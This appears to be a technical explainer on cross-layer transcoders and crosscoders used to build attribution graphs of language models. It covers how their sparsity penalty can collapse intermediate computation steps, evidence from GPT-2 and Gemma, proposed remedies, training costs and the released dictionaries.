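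A cross-layer transcoder can represent a two-step computation in two ways. A single early feature can write the results of both steps, or each step can have its own feature. To compare them, we assume that all decoder vectors have length 1, all activations are equal, and c times the activation is again 1.

| Penalty | One early feature writes both | Two features, one per step |
|---|---|---|
| tanh of the joint length (the usual choice) | 0.89 | 1.52 |
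| tanh of the summed lengths | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| Summed lengths without tanh | 2 | 2 |
| A separate tanh for each decoder vector, then summed | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Count of active features | 1 | 2 |

Skipping the step lowers the usual penalty by about 40%. The reduction is larger for dictionaries that penalise or fix the number of active features directly, as the Gemma Scope 2 CLTs do.

Shallow networks can approximate deep ones but often need far more units, which ought to push the CLT back towards the model's own steps. But according to the study, features have to be active at layer 0 anyway, and an active feature can write to later layers with almost no increase in the sparsity penalty. Unused features also add very little to the penalty, so a lookup table with a million entries counts as sparse if only one entry is active at a time.

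The dictionary's size still limits how often a transcoder can replace an intermediate step with a table of combinations. Two XORs have four true combinations, but a language model may combine hundreds of subjects with hundreds of relations. If the table would need more entries than the dictionary has, keeping the intermediate step lowers the reconstruction error more. The researchers accept that their toy model may be unrepresentative for this reason.

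### Where the features go in real models

If early features do extra work in real CLTs, more features should be active at early layers and fewer at late ones. To check this, the researchers trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens of web text. Both had 10,000 features per layer, with an average of about 12 to 15 active. The researchers trained the PLTs for all layers together on a summed loss, so that joint training couldn't explain a difference between the CLTs and PLTs.

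In the CLT, L0 at layer 0 was often more than three times as high as at later layers, and the last layers were especially sparse. In the PLTs, L0 was similar across layers. Because the two kinds of dictionary were compared under nearly matched conditions, this difference rules out the idea that GPT-2's early layers simply need more features.

The L0 pattern doesn't establish that the CLT skipped any steps, because legitimate merging has the same effect. When a CLT replaces the chain of seven Copenhagen features with features at layer 1, more features are active in early layers and fewer in later ones, whether or not the chain contained a real intermediate result. According to the study, a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to one that bypasses the layers in between.

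The second test used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers took 20 memorised passages, 20 prompts they had written and 20 sentences from the internet, although the caption of the resulting plot gives 45 prompts in total. For each graph, they added up the positive edges that start from each layer's features. With PLTs, the running total grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last, while with the CLT nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1.

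The difference is striking, but this comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2. The CLT came from Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Google's first Gemma Scope release, so they may differ in much more than which layers their features can write to. The researchers describe their evidence from language models as indirect because there is no known circuit to compare it with.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in their 2025 paper. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph does not show this loop. They wrote that if the original model has the loop, the CLT is unfaithful. The original model might not have it, because the loop comes from the PLT, which is also a replacement model.

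### Two readings of the MIT licence

The most detailed case involves the MIT licence, a short software licence found in a huge number of code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. The model may have only memorised the sentence, or it may also use its general knowledge of grammar.

The PLT graph has two important groups of features in its late layers. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". Only "sell" fits both groups. The verb features get their input from the verbs earlier in the list and from features for legal and software text. The "sell" features depend on a larger circuit that recognises the "and/or" construction and the licence. Some direct connections from the licence's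 words may represent memorisation. On this reading, the general grammar circuit is always active, and memorisation adds a correction.

The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell" words and one that fires on exactly the commas in the licence's list of verbs. But their inputs come mostly from features in layers 0 and 1 that represent single tokens or fire almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the group of verb-list features. On this reading, the model looks up a memorised sentence and makes little use of grammar.

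The researchers then tested the verb-list features on other text. A language model wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features fired where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Setting the features to −0.7 times their normal activation changed the model's prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling". In a licence the researchers had invented, the same change shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

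These results favour the PLT reading but aren't conclusive. A feature that works the same way in an invented licence can't be part of one memorised sentence, so absorbing it into a feature for the MIT licence would hide that it is general. However, steering shows only that the later layers respond when someone changes this direction, not that "sell" normally depends on it. A hit rate of 11 out of 20 is also modest for a feature that is supposed to represent lists of verbs in general.

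The researchers also raise the opposite possibility, that Gemma uses a shallow lookup here and the PLT has added intermediate steps that the model doesn't take. PLTs can add spurious structure, as the memorised input in the absolute-value example showed. Olah found that such memorisation depends on how often the input repeats multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. The MIT licence is repeated very often in training data, so either kind of transcoder could have learned a spurious memorisation feature from it.

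In the discussion of the study, Lange said that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which ought to be the simplest case. The team couldn't yet explain why. If CLTs do fail there, the CLT may have missed the verb-list features because it handles memorised text badly, and a licence may be a poor test of depth collapse in particular. A comparison on ordinary text would be more convincing.

### Does a skipped step matter if the predictions are right?

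One reader of the study replied that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about a model's behaviour on new inputs. The reader argued that the toy example would be more compelling if the researchers tried inputs other than 1 and −1.

The simplified lookup table from earlier fails this test. It matches the original model on all 16 inputs, but because its mechanism is different, it gives a wrong answer when a is raised from 1 to 2 in the false input in the table. In the original model, e becomes ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2, and i becomes ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. In the lookup table, the best-matching features receive 2 + 1 + 0 − 3 = 0, so i stays at 0. The trained CLT has different weights and might give another value.

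Lange welcomed the suggestion but wouldn't equate faithfulness with good predictions on new inputs. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other. A second reader asked whether it matters that the CLT uses one layer, given that a single MLP can compute the toy function. Lange answered that the real circuit has two steps, and that the point of a CLT is to learn how the model solved the task.

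The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because researchers can change a model's internal state as well as its input. Erasing e distinguishes the two accounts of the XOR model even on an input where their outputs match. Researchers can perhaps ignore a skipped step if they only want to forecast behaviour and the forecasts hold up. But they can't ignore it if they want to remove a capability by suppressing the intermediate feature, or to check whether a model calculates an answer or recalls it. A CLT that tends to turn calculations into lookups is badly suited to that check.

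The second reader also thought the licence case might only show that the CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. Lange agreed that the CLT had missed it, but said the loss function makes such gaps systematic and that the team was working on more cases. The GPT-2 result is evidence of a general shift towards early layers, but how often that shift removes a real step is still unknown.

### What might fix it

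The study lists several remedies, none of which the researchers had systematically tested. They think the most promising near-term experiment is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of their joint length. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about N instead of about √N, the same as for using a separate feature at each layer.

Jakob Hansen had already tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3, and reported little difference in how L0 was spread across the layers. The decoder lengths and activations varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. Hansen suggested that a further penalty on the decoder lengths might help. The experiment was small and informal, described in a comment, and it measured L0, which is only a symptom.

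The tanh probably explains the result. The summed lengths still go through it, and it has nearly flattened out by then, so the penalty on the skipping feature rises only from 0.89 to 0.96, while the penalty on the two-step version is still 1.52. The change would work much better on weak activations, where the tanh is almost a straight line. When c times the activation is 0.1, the skipping feature's penalty is 0.140 under the usual formula and 0.197 under the new one, compared with 0.199 for two features.

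Applying a separate tanh to each decoder vector would remove the penalty reduction for merging features at every strength. This would also weaken the incentive to merge features that do belong together, since a merged "Texas" feature would be penalized as much as its two halves together. Merging could still help the CLT by freeing a place in the dictionary. *CLT-Forge*, a training library released a month after the study, keeps the usual penalty on the joint length.

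A more drastic option is to limit how far a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. That would rule out the longest jumps, and CLTs would take less compute to train. The researchers call it an 80/20 solution, because a CLT could still collapse several steps within each window of layers and chain windows together. It wouldn't have helped in the toy model, where the skipped step lies between neighbouring layers. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders with windows of different widths, but they measured only the loss, so their results don't show whether narrower windows preserve more steps.

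The other two proposals have clearer drawbacks. A penalty on uneven L0 could force a layer to use features even when it computes little. An extra loss that rewards features whose activations track the MLP's real neurons would have caught the empty layer 1 in the toy model, but in a real model a good feature may be spread over many neurons and track none of them closely.

Jacobian matching, which Olah proposed for single-layer transcoders, seems well suited to this problem too. At the true input, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount in the original model but doesn't change the CLT's predicted i, because no layer-1 feature reads e. Matching the Jacobians would therefore penalise the skipped step directly. This is an inference from the equations, and there appears to be no published test of it on a CLT.

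Until one of these methods works, researchers can still check for the problem. The study recommends comparing L0 by layer between a CLT and PLTs, and treating a layer with active neurons but no active features as a strong warning sign. For a particular edge that spans many layers, a causal test is better. Researchers can block information from passing between the layers the edge skips and see whether the effect survives.

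### Do crosscoders share the fault?

We can't answer this question from published measurements, since the XOR study covers only transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 about hopping back to early features, which applies here, and said that how to validate such graphs was still an open question. The rest of this section is mostly inference from how crosscoders work.

A weakly causal crosscoder (WCC) can skip a step in the toy model. Its first group of features reads the residual stream after the first MLP, which already contains e, f, g and h. The encoder of a feature in this group can therefore compute i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which the model doesn't compute until its second MLP. The feature can then write i into the reconstruction of the next layer, so no feature at that layer has to fire.

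The 2024 crosscoder penalty already sums the lengths of the decoder vectors, without a tanh. This is the remedy proposed for CLTs, in a stronger form than the one Hansen tried, but it protects crosscoders only partly because they have to reconstruct everything that persists in the residual stream.

Suppose the first layer writes a vector v, and the second MLP reads v and adds a perpendicular vector w. All vectors have length 1 and all activations are 1.

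| Dictionary, with summed lengths and no tanh | One early feature writes v and w | A second feature writes w |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| WCC | 1 + √2 = 2.41 | (1 + 1) + 1 = 3 |

Skipping the step gives the CLT no advantage. The WCC's early feature has to write v at the second layer anyway, since v is still there. Adding w to the same decoder vector lengthens it from 1 to 1.41, which increases the penalty less than a new feature would. Summing the lengths removes the advantage of writing to more layers, but putting two concepts into one decoder vector still reduces the penalty. Later crosscoders may be even less protected against skipping steps, because Anthropic's 2025 training recipe for them includes a tanh.

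Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of some crosscoder features drift rapidly across layers. This could happen because a feature has absorbed later steps, so that its early decoder vectors contain v and its late ones contain more and more of w. It could also happen because the model moves a single concept from one direction to another. To tell these cases apart, researchers could remove v at an early layer, check whether w disappears, and then test whether v and w have different effects on the output.

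*fmxcoders* reports that standard crosscoder features depend on only one or two layers. This doesn't rule out skipped steps, because it concerns only the encoders' inputs. A feature can depend on one layer and still have decoder vectors that include the results of ten later MLPs. Making features depend on more layers, as the study recommends, might increase the risk, since a single feature could then include any step between those layers.

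The SAE graphs of Kamath and colleagues use attribution between adjacent layers. Every edge passes through just one of the model's original layers, so no learned decoder can carry a signal around the original MLP. Applied to the XOR model on the true input, the method would give i edges from e and h. The inputs a, b, c and d are still in the residual stream at that point, but the second MLP doesn't read them, so their direct edges to i would be exactly zero.

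The SAEs could still lack a feature for the intermediate result, or combine it with others. The edge through the MLP is also a gradient, so e and h would each get a credit of 1 even though the output is only 1. These errors distort a step but don't remove the layer where it happens.

Using a WCC in place of the separate SAEs brings part of the problem back. Suppose a third MLP turns w into u. The edge into u passes through the original third MLP, so it correctly includes the effect of w. But if the early feature's decoder vector for layer 2 contains both v and w, the graph attributes that effect to the early feature, which is labeled "v". The graph then shows an edge from v to u and omits w, much as it would with a collapsed CLT. Short edges can't prevent this error, because it comes from a single node representing both v and w.

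Nobody seems to have measured how often the large WCCs that researchers use for circuits skip steps that the model takes. Training a small WCC on the XOR model would be an easy first test, because that model has only 16 inputs and five neurons, so its actual steps are known.

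## What does each cost to train, and which trained ones are available?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a language model can have many times as many parameters as the model itself, and most of them are in the CLT's decoders.

### Counting vectors

Nearly all of a feature's parameters are in its encoder and decoder vectors, each as wide as the residual stream. An SAE or PLT feature has two vectors. A CLT feature has one encoder vector, plus one decoder vector for its own layer and one for each later layer. In a model with L layers, a first-layer feature has L decoder vectors and a last-layer feature has one. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is (L + 1)/2, or roughly L/2. With F features per layer and a stream of width d, the total number of parameters is

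P = F · L · d · (L + 3)/2

If the number of features per layer (F) stays fixed, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the depth. Going from 26 layers to 52 multiplies it by 3.8. If the total number of features (F · L) stays fixed instead, the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the depth.

A weakly causal crosscoder (WCC) over all layers has the same number of decoder vectors as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In a WCC over four chosen layers, each feature has four, three, two or one decoder vectors, an average of 2.5. An acausal crosscoder takes the most compute to train, since every feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector at every layer.

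| Dictionary | Vectors per feature | Parameters for 2 million features (26 layers, width 2,304) |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs or PLTs | 2 | 9 billion |
| WCC over four layers | 3.5 | 16 billion |
| CLT, or WCC over all layers | 14.5 | 67 billion |
| Acausal crosscoder over all layers | 52 | 240 billion |

Google DeepMind trained four-layer WCCs for every size of Gemma 3 but CLTs only for the two smallest, probably because CLTs need many more parameters for the larger models. With 512,000 features in total, a CLT needs about 9 billion parameters for the 1B model and about 90 billion for the 27B model. A four-layer WCC with the same number of features needs only about 10 billion for the 27B model.

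### Checking a published estimate

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, at 50% efficiency.

The estimate can be checked by counting operations. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, as listed in Google's *Gemma Scope*, and a width of 2,304, so the CLT has the 67 billion parameters in the table. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. The total is 6 × 67 billion × 1 billion ≈ 4 × 10²⁰, about 5% above the published figure. For Gemma 2 9B (42 layers, width 3,584), with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, the same method gives 7.3 × 10²¹. The published figure is 6.9 × 10²¹, or 3,844 H100 hours.

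Running the original model to collect its activations takes about 1% of the CLT's training compute here, counting two operations per model parameter and token as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does. For small PLTs, this step can take more compute than the rest of training. In that paper's example of transcoders with 8,000 features per layer for a 7.6-billion-parameter model, it takes about 60% of the total.

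Training can take much more GPU time than the formula suggests. *CLT-Forge* reports training a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about 20 billion parameters. At 50% efficiency, training on 307 million tokens should have taken about 21 H100 hours. The run took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 141 GPU hours, nearly seven times the estimate. The estimate of 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B is therefore probably too low for a team without Anthropic's infrastructure.

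Memory is often a tighter limit than compute. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues found that the parameters can be stored as 16-bit numbers, but that training usually became unstable unless the optimiser's two running averages per parameter were 32-bit. That makes 10 bytes per parameter. The Gemma 2 2B example therefore needs 670 GB before counting gradients and activations, which is more than the 640 GB on eight 80 GB H100s.

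### CLTs and PLTs at the same cost

For a 26-layer model, a CLT with 2 million features takes as much compute to train as PLTs with 14.5 million. Comparing the two at the same number of features therefore favours the CLT.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared them using equal training compute. CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance, which offsets the extra compute needed for each feature. CLTs also did better in the joint review's comparison on GPT-2 at equal parameter counts.

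The extra decoders seem to be worth training, at least by the usual measures, which don't test for skipped steps. PLTs still have a practical advantage because researchers can train them one layer at a time, while a CLT needs all its layers in memory together. Ameisen and colleagues expect that groups who find PLTs easier to implement can get interesting results with them too.

### What engineering can save

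The largest potential reduction in compute comes from skipping inactive features in the decoder. The encoder has to evaluate every feature to find out which are active, but the decoder needs only the vectors of the active ones. With 2 million features and an L0 of 100, it can skip 99.995% of them. Ordinary matrix multiplication still processes all the zeros, whereas specialized GPU routines called sparse kernels load only the active features' vectors.

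Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels, which they didn't use, could cut a CLT's operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 13 for Gemma 2 2B. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels and report that compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. WCCs should benefit in the same way. In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues suggested that with sparse kernels, WCCs might even need less training compute than per-layer SAEs to reach the same loss.

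The saving is smaller early in training, when many features are still active and dense multiplication is faster. *CLT-Forge* switches to its sparse routine once L0 falls below a threshold, which is about 100 when each layer has 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The Llama CLT passed that threshold a third of the way through training. The saving also depends on the sparse implementation. In the joint review's benchmark, a forward pass took 8.35 seconds with the slowest one and 0.84 seconds with the fastest.

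Large CLTs also need sharding, which splits the parameters across GPUs, because sparse kernels don't make the dictionary smaller. With feature sharding, each GPU stores some of the features and calculates what they write to every layer, and the GPUs then add up their results. This solves the memory problem, but each GPU sends L times as much data over the network for a CLT as it would for PLTs, while doing the same amount of arithmetic. The decoders can instead be split by output coordinate, so that the GPUs exchange only the active features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on four GPUs and reached 47.8% of the theoretical speed, compared with 40% for feature sharding.

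McDougall and colleagues also saved time by starting each multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones, which are easier to train in parallel. They don't say how much time this saved. They set a high target for L0 at first and lowered it over 50,000 steps. In one WCC, the decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values. The team takes this as a sign that the single-layer features were good approximations, but it could also mean that training got stuck near its starting point.

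Training can also take a lot of storage. Saving the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a 1B Llama model takes more than 130 TB. *CLT-Forge* can compress them by a factor of up to 3.6, but this introduces an error of 12.5%, which is quite large compared with the finished CLT's own error of about 25%. EleutherAI's library computes activations as it needs them instead of storing them, so it can't shuffle the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results, while the joint review found that it made training less stable but had little effect on the final dictionary.

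Another approach is to use fewer decoder parameters. Letting each feature write only to its own layer and the next five would cut the parameters of a 26-layer CLT by more than half. This limit is also a proposed remedy for skipped steps. The joint review tested "incremental" CLTs, in which features share the weights that write to a given layer. They did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With linear skip paths, they matched ordinary CLTs of the same size, a result the researchers were still investigating.

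### Dictionaries anyone can download

Most people who want an attribution graph don't need to train a replacement model, because trained ones are already available. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is the largest collection, and Hanna and colleagues list the other main sets that work with circuit-tracer, their open-source program for building graphs. BluelightAI has released two more CLTs in *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders*.

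| Model | Dictionary | Layers | Features | L0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | CLT | All | 256,000 or 512,000 | 50 or 150 | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, all five sizes | WCC | Four | 64,000 to 1 million | 50 or 150 | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, all five sizes | PLTs | All | 16,000 or 256,000 per layer | 10 or 100 per layer | McDougall and colleagues |
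| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | All 26 | 426,000 or 2.5 million | Not listed | Hanna and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | All 16 | 524,000 | Not listed | Hanna and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS 20B | CLT | All | 131,000 (total or per layer not stated) | Not listed | Hanna and colleagues |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | CLT | All 28 | 573,000 | Not listed | BluelightAI |

The L0 values for Gemma 3 are training targets. The joint review recommends choosing a dictionary with about five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wants to keep after pruning.

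The model card for Gemma 3 4B also describes a folder of CLTs. The description was probably copied from the cards for smaller models, because the card's introduction and the technical paper both list CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models.

For circuit analysis, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the PLTs with linear skip paths rather than the CLTs. It also suggests the narrower PLTs, with 16,000 features per layer, because graphs for large models take a lot of computation. For a full graph of the 4B, 12B or 27B model, the collection offers only PLTs. Circuit-tracer also supports PLTs for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

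Circuit-tracer can load only the decoder vectors that a prompt needs, so using a CLT takes much less memory than training one. It can generate graphs for Gemma 2 2B on Google Colab's free 15 GB GPUs. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, a January 2026 update fixed a bug that had inflated the error nodes for transcoders with skip paths, including those for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3, so anyone reusing older graphs should check which version produced them.

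Neuronpedia builds graphs in the browser. For Gemma 2 2B, users can switch between PLTs and a CLT on the same prompt, which is a quick way to look for steps the CLT may have skipped. The site's CLT features come from the larger of the two dictionaries, which has about 98,000 features per layer (Hanna and Piotrowski, *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*). Neuronpedia also supports Qwen3-4B and, with attention features, Qwen3-1.7B.

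Researchers who need a CLT for another model can train one with *CLT-Forge*, which also labels the features automatically and passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer.

### Which of them allow a full graph?

All the CLTs in the table, and the PLTs that cover every layer, can be used to build the usual full graph with attention patterns frozen. The released WCCs can't, because they have features at only four layers.

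| Gemma 3 model | Layers in the model | Layers the WCC covers (counting from 0) | Largest step between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 5, 9, 12, 15 | 4 |
| 1B | 26 | 7, 13, 17, 22 | 6 |
| 4B | 34 | 9, 17, 22, 29 | 8 |
| 12B | 48 | 12, 24, 31, 41 | 12 |
| 27B | 62 | 16, 31, 40, 53 | 15 |

In the 27B model, an edge from a feature at layer 16 to one at layer 31 would combine a huge number of paths through 15 layers of attention heads and depend on gradients through those layers' original MLPs. The graph would have no nodes between the prompt's tokens and layer 16, or between layer 53 and the output. Even in the 270M model, the closest features are three layers apart.

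Gemma Scope 2 includes residual-stream SAEs for every layer of every model, which researchers could use to build the kind of graph that Kamath and colleagues describe. They would have to write much of the software themselves, because circuit-tracer works with transcoders. The SAEs also don't merge duplicate features as a crosscoder does.

No WCC that covers every layer of a language model is available, including Anthropic's 10-million-feature WCC for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training compute alone doesn't explain the absence of such WCCs for small models. A WCC with 512,000 features over all 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B would have about 9 billion parameters, less than half as many as the Llama CLT that *CLT-Forge* trained in under 18 hours on one eight-GPU machine.
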